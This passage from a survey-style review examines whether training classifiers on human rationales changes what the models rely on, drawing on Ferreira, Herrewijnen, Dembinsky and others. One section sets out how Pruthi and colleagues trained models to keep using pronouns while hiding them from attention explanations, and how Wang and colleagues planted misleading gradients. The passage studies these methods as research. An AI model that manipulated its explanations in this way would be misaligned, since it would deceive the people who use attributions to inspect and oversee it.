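An explanation loss falls whenever the guided technique's scores move closer to the human rationale. This can happen because the model now relies more on the marked words, or because training altered the attention weights or derivatives without changing the basis of the predictions. The guided scores look the same in both cases, so researchers need other evidence, such as scores from a different attribution method or predictions on test texts where the two kinds of model would differ.

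### Misleading attention and misleading gradients

Two teams deliberately produced the second outcome. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers to give as little attention as possible to words the classifiers needed. The added loss is −λ log(1 − m), where m is the share of attention on these words. It is 0 when m is 0 and grows without limit as m approaches 1.

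One of their datasets consists of Wikipedia biographies labelled male or female only by their pronouns. With the pronouns hidden, a recurrent network was right 63.3% of the time. With the pronouns visible, it was right every time and gave them 96.8% of its attention. After training with the penalty at λ = 0.1, it was still right every time, but the pronouns received less than a millionth of one per cent of the attention. It must still have used them, because the other words don't determine the label nearly as well. The penalty sometimes reduced accuracy. In a sentiment task that paired each review with an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, penalizing attention to the whole review lowered accuracy from 76.9% to 60.6%.

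Pruthi and colleagues found two ways the networks still used the forbidden words despite the penalty. In a recurrent network, information about a pronoun also reaches the states of neighbouring words, where attention can pick it up. When the researchers blocked this route, the vectors of the forbidden words tended to grow longer, which made up for their small attention weights.

Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, made gradient-based attributions misleading by merging a BERT classifier with a smaller network. They trained the smaller network to give every label the same probability, so that it would hardly affect the merged model's predictions, and to have very large gradients on words they chose. A network can do both because a gradient measures only the effect of tiny changes to the input. For example, 0.01 · sin(1000x) never gets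 further than 0.01 from zero, but its slope reaches 10.

On film-review sentences, the merged classifier made the same prediction as the original 99% of the time. A version of Input×Gradient that ignores signs ranked the first word highest in 8.3% of sentences before the merger and in 99.5% after it. Integrated Gradients changed much less, from 2.2% to 2.8%, because it averages the slope along a path, and steep rises and falls largely cancel. But when Wang and colleagues also trained the original classifier to have small gradients, its share rose to 47.8%.

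The explanation loss used to train on human rationales rewards changes of this kind, even though the people using it don't intend to hide anything. It therefore matters whether ordinary training produces them.

### Checking with techniques that played no part in training

Ferreira and colleagues trained BigBird-RoBERTa on film-review sentences from SST-2, guiding either top-layer attention, attention rollout or Input×Gradient. They repeated each configuration with 15 random seeds, then scored the models with all three techniques and with ALTI and DecompX, which they used only for checking. If guidance made the models rely more on the marked words, the unguided techniques should also have detected it.

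They measured plausibility mainly by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen marked word has a higher score than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Random scores give an AUC of 50% on average. In the earlier example, "a truly wonderful little film", the marked words "truly" and "wonderful" scored 0.1 and 0.4, and the other three scored 0.1, 0.1 and 0.3. "Wonderful" scored higher than all three unmarked words, while "truly" tied with two and scored lower than one. Counting a tie as half a win gives 4 wins in 6 comparisons, so the AUC is 67%.

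These are the average AUC values on the SST-2 development set, in per cent:

| Guided technique | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input×Gradient | ALTI | DecompX with classifier | DecompX without classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 | 57.5 |
| Top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 | 57.8 |
| Rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 | 57.4 |
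| Input×Gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 | 57.6 |

Guiding attention raised its own AUC by 43 points but barely changed the AUC of either version of DecompX. Among the unguided techniques, only ALTI's AUC rose noticeably, by 5.5 points. ALTI uses the top layer's attention weights in its calculation, so its rise may reflect the change in that layer rather than a change in what the model relies on. Guiding rollout or Input×Gradient hardly affected even the guided technique's own scores.

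AUC could miss a change that doesn't favour the marked words, so Ferreira and colleagues also compared each technique's full ranking of the words between ordinary and guided models. Except for the attention rankings, the rankings from ordinary and guided models agreed about as well as those from two ordinary models with different seeds.

The attention-guided models were still somewhat better out of domain, with average F1 rising from 91.0 to 93.1 on long film reviews and from 94.4 to 95.1 on Yelp. The gain on film reviews is only about 1.6 standard errors, even with 15 seeds. Much of the improvement came from fewer runs doing very badly, and the standard deviation on film reviews fell from 4.4 to 2.4. Guidance could have this effect by making training more stable, without making the model rely more on the words people marked.

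### Why a single layer is easy to satisfy

Suppose a rationale marks only "wonderful", and the classification token gives all its top-layer attention to the position of "wonderful". The single-layer scores match the rationale perfectly. But if a lower layer built the vector at that position equally from "wonderful" and "film", the classifier may rely on both words equally. Tracing the attention weights down to the input gives each word a score of 0.5. A loss on these traced scores would be large, and it could fall only if the lower layer changed too.

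Ferreira and colleagues derive the same difference from the gradient of rollout. Let aₗ be the rollout scores at layer l, hₗ the hidden vectors there, θ the model's parameters and ρ the function that computes the scores. Then

∂aₗ/∂θ = (∂ρ/∂hₗ)(∂hₗ/∂θ) + (∂ρ/∂hₗ₋₁)(∂hₗ₋₁/∂θ) + (∂ρ/∂aₗ₋₁)(∂aₗ₋₁/∂θ)

The last term contains the derivative of the scores one layer down, which has a term for the layer below that, and so on to the input. Top-layer attention has only the first two terms. Training on it can still change the lower layers, because they produce the vectors that enter the top layer, but the loss doesn't depend on which words those vectors contain.

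This explains why attention guidance can succeed so easily, though it doesn't prove that lower layers stay the same. Ferreira and colleagues checked that separately by computing AUC at each layer, and found that guiding attention made the scores more plausible only in the model's top layers.

### Forcing the explanation loss down

Rollout should be harder to satisfy in this way, yet guiding it had almost no effect in the first experiment, apparently because training barely reduced its explanation loss. When Ferreira and colleagues trained on the explanation loss alone, it reached a minimum of 0.030 for attention and 0.032 for rollout. Training on both losses together reduced it only to 0.040 and 0.064. They had chosen the training settings by classification loss, which favours runs that do little to match the rationales.

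In a second experiment they minimised the classification loss under the condition that the explanation loss stay close to its minimum. The method adjusts λ during training, raising it while the explanation loss is above the limit. The table gives AUC on the SST-2 development set and F1 on the test sets, in per cent:

| Guided technique | Its own AUC | AUC, DecompX with classifier | AUC, DecompX without classifier | F1, SST-2 | F1, long film reviews | F1, Yelp | F1, Amazon |
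|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 58.5 | 57.5 | 94.4 | 91.0 | 94.4 | 83.9 |
| Top-layer attention | 87.6 | 57.6 | 56.8 | 94.5 | 90.6 | 94.5 | 83.4 |
| Rollout | 89.1 | 76.9 | 81.3 | 91.1 | 89.6 | 92.4 | 81.4 |
| Input×Gradient | 81.5 | 61.3 | 64.8 | 91.6 | 75.8 | 89.0 | 80.0 |

Attention now matched the rationales even better, but the DecompX score still didn't change. With rollout, the score for DecompX without the classifier step rose from 57.5 to 81.3, which is good evidence that the model's internal computation changed. But these models performed worse on every test set in the table, including the out-of-domain ones.

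Ferreira and colleagues conclude that a technique has to cover the whole model to change the other techniques' scores. Their results support this clearly for rollout but much less clearly for Input×Gradient, which also covers every layer. Guiding Input×Gradient raised its own AUC by about 31 points but raised the AUC of DecompX with the classifier by less than 3, and F1 on long film reviews fell sharply to 75.8, with a standard deviation of 15. Wang and colleagues' merged classifier may help explain this. A function's derivatives can look right at the input even when the function behaves differently a short distance away, so covering every layer doesn't by itself make a technique hard to satisfy.

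The fall in accuracy doesn't prove that relying on the marked words is harmful. The rationales in SST-2 come from an automatic procedure that converts sentiment labels on phrases into marked words, and it marks nearly half of all tokens. The rollout target assigns equal weight to every marked token, and training the model to match it may lower accuracy. Rollout also ignores much of what each layer does, and forcing it towards a fixed pattern could damage useful processing.

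Ferreira and colleagues found a further result that doesn't depend on this extreme setting. Models trained in the same way with different seeds varied in how plausible their scores were, but the researchers found no relation between plausibility and out-of-domain F1, even when they measured plausibility on the out-of-domain texts themselves. A developer therefore has no reason to expect the run with the most human-like scores to generalise best.

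### Random words in place of rationales

If the marked words aren't responsible for the gains, training on other words should also produce gains. Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BERT, are you paying attention?*, tested this on BERT and DeBERTa. For each training text, they randomly chose as many words as the human rationale contained, from outside the rationale where possible. They trained the last layer's attention to match either the rationale or the random words, on sentiment, hate speech and stance detection, usually with three seeds per setting.

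Guiding attributions toward random words often helped as much as guiding them toward human rationales. With 200 training sentences from SST and squared error as the explanation loss, BERT's F1 was 0.37 without guidance, 0.87 with human rationales and 0.86 with random words. A classifier that always gives the same label scores close to 0.37, so guidance mainly helped in runs where training would otherwise have failed. With 1,472 long film reviews, training already worked without guidance, and the three scores were 0.92, 0.92 and 0.89.

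Herrewijnen and colleagues suggest that the explanation loss acts as noise that makes it harder for the model to memorise the training texts. To test this, they shuffled the labels, so that the model could fit them only by memorising. The ordinary BERT began to overfit after about 100 steps, but the guided models did not, whether their targets were human or random. This supports their suggestion, although the guided models might just have been learning more slowly.

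In contrast, Stacey and colleagues' shuffled targets slightly lowered accuracy in natural language inference. Their training set has about 549,000 pairs, so overfitting was probably a smaller problem, and reducing it would have done less to offset the interference from a useless target.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also used SHAP as an independent check, on 100 test texts for most datasets. In BERT trained on all the SST sentences, guidance with the Kullback–Leibler loss raised the AUC of attention from 0.49 to 0.83, while SHAP's AUC went from 0.64 to 0.61. In DeBERTa trained on all of HateXplain, SHAP's AUC did rise with human rationales, from 0.57 to between 0.68 and 0.75, depending on the loss. But random words raised it to between 0.65 and 0.74, so the content of the rationales can't account for most of the rise.

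*Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* takes the opposite view, that supervised attention gives explanations that are both plausible and faithful. The two positions can be compatible. If a hate-speech classifier already relies on slurs and annotators also mark them, training can align the attention weights with those slurs, which improves the explanation without changing what the model relies on.

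### A planted punctuation cue

Herrewijnen and colleagues' last experiment tests behaviour directly. They altered 25%, 50% or 75% of 500 long film reviews. In the altered positive reviews, they changed every full stop and question mark to an exclamation mark, and in the altered negative ones, they changed every full stop and exclamation mark to a question mark. A model that learns this cue will do well on test reviews with the same pattern and fail when the pattern is reversed. A model that ignores punctuation should do about equally well on both sets of test reviews.

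These are BERT's F1 scores with squared error as the explanation loss:

| Altered training reviews | Test reviews | No guidance | Random words | Human rationales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Reversed cue | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| 25% | Unaltered | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| 50% | Reversed cue | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
| 50% | Unaltered | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| 75% | Reversed cue | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
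| 75% | Unaltered | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.83 |

Here human rationales had an effect that random words didn't. The random words never included exclamation or question marks, so both kinds of target drew attention away from the cue, and the difference must come from the words they drew it to. The improvement on reversed cues is limited, since an F1 of 0.27 means that the classifier still followed the punctuation in most reviews, and it almost vanished when more of the training reviews had the cue. The gain on unaltered reviews, by contrast, was largest when 75% of the training reviews had the cue. Guidance seems to have helped BERT learn about sentiment as well as punctuation, though BERT still usually followed the punctuation when the two conflicted.

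DeBERTa learned the cue less readily. With absolute error and 75% of reviews altered, its F1 on reversed cues was 0.05 without guidance, 0.20 with random words and 0.37 with human rationales. The size of these effects is uncertain because each is an average over only three seeds, and DeBERTa's scores varied widely. For BERT with human rationales, the reported standard deviation on reversed cues is 0.00 at all three percentages, which seems too small for three separately trained models.

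SHAP's attributions did not reflect the change. At 25%, BERT's F1 on reversed cues rose from 0.07 to 0.27, while the AUC of SHAP went from 0.59 to 0.58. Herrewijnen and colleagues consider that SHAP may be unable to detect subtle changes in how a model decides, but their scoring method alone may explain the result. Their AUC compares human rationale words with all other words and doesn't measure punctuation separately.

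By a rough calculation, the AUC could have changed only slightly. The reviews average 489 tokens, of which 33 belong to the rationale. Suppose 25 of the other 456 are the altered punctuation marks. Even if all 25 went from ranking above every rationale word to ranking below every one, the AUC would rise by only 25/456, or about 0.05. The actual change would be much smaller, because the classifier still followed the cue in most reviews. Comparing SHAP's scores for the punctuation marks with and without guidance would be a far better test.

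The same doubt applies less strongly to Ferreira and colleagues' results. Their sentences are short, with nearly half the tokens marked, and they compared complete rankings, which could have revealed changes anywhere in a sentence. But the researchers didn't plant a cue, so they couldn't have seen an improvement that appears only when a misleading feature competes with the marked words.

### Other tasks and images

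*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* tested attention guidance on six datasets, in 14 versions, with four models of 110 to 160 million parameters. Average F1 over three seeds rose in 6 of the 14 versions for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. The total, 27 of 56, is about what chance would produce if guidance had no effect.

BERT's gains were more consistent than the other models'. The 95% interval was entirely above zero for 83% of BERT's average gains, 43% of Pythia's, 25% of ModernBERT's and none of GPT-Neo's. BERT's best result was in recognising arguments about topics absent from the training data, where guidance multiplied F1 by 1.14, compared with 1.01 on familiar topics. The other three models showed no gain on unfamiliar topics. The paper didn't include training on random words, so BERT's improvement could come from the rationales or from the kind of noise that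 Herrewijnen and colleagues describe.

Image classifiers allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers can build pictures in which they know which pixels matter. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, placed pictures of clothes on photographic backgrounds and added misleading cues, such as a coloured patch that usually matched the label. They tested each VisFIS loss separately.

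The losses on attribution scores raised the share of attribution inside the clothes by up to 14 percentage points on average, but they raised accuracy without the cue's help by at most 1.6 points. Training the classifier on pictures with only the clothes left in raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. This approach uses the same human annotation but changes the classifier's input, so it can't succeed by altering the scores alone. It worked poorly when the cue was a tint over the whole picture, because removing the background leaves the tint on the clothes.

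Dembinsky and colleagues used the plain gradient as the guided technique. The gains in plausibility carried over well to other gradient-based methods, but only weakly to occlusion, LIME and SHAP. Ferreira and colleagues found a similar pattern for attention in text, using a different family of methods and a different kind of model.

### Small models and untested kinds of guidance

The evidence on text comes mostly from small encoders. Ferreira and colleagues used one model and one task, and the largest model in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* is about one-fiftieth the size of the 8-billion-parameter Llama on which researchers now run deletion tests. Larger models might need less help from rationales, as the smaller gains for DeBERTa suggest, or they might satisfy the loss even more easily without changing their predictions, but these experiments don't show which.

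The range of guided techniques is just as narrow. Herrewijnen and colleagues and *Learning from Sufficient Rationales* guided only attention, and Ferreira and colleagues added rollout and Input×Gradient. DecompX was too slow and used too much memory to be practical, so nobody knows whether guiding it would keep rollout's effect on the model's computation without the loss of accuracy.

None of these text studies trained on perturbation-based attributions either. Doing so might give different results, because these scores are differences between the model's outputs. To lower the occlusion score of a group name, training has to make the output change less when a padding token replaces the name. The model could still lower the score by responding unusually to padding tokens, or by relying on two redundant words, since removing only one of them wouldn't change the output. But it couldn't lower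 the score just by moving attention from one position to another. Kennedy and colleagues' penalty on group names did change their classifier's predictions on news articles, although it covered only 25 words and wasn't designed to match a full rationale.
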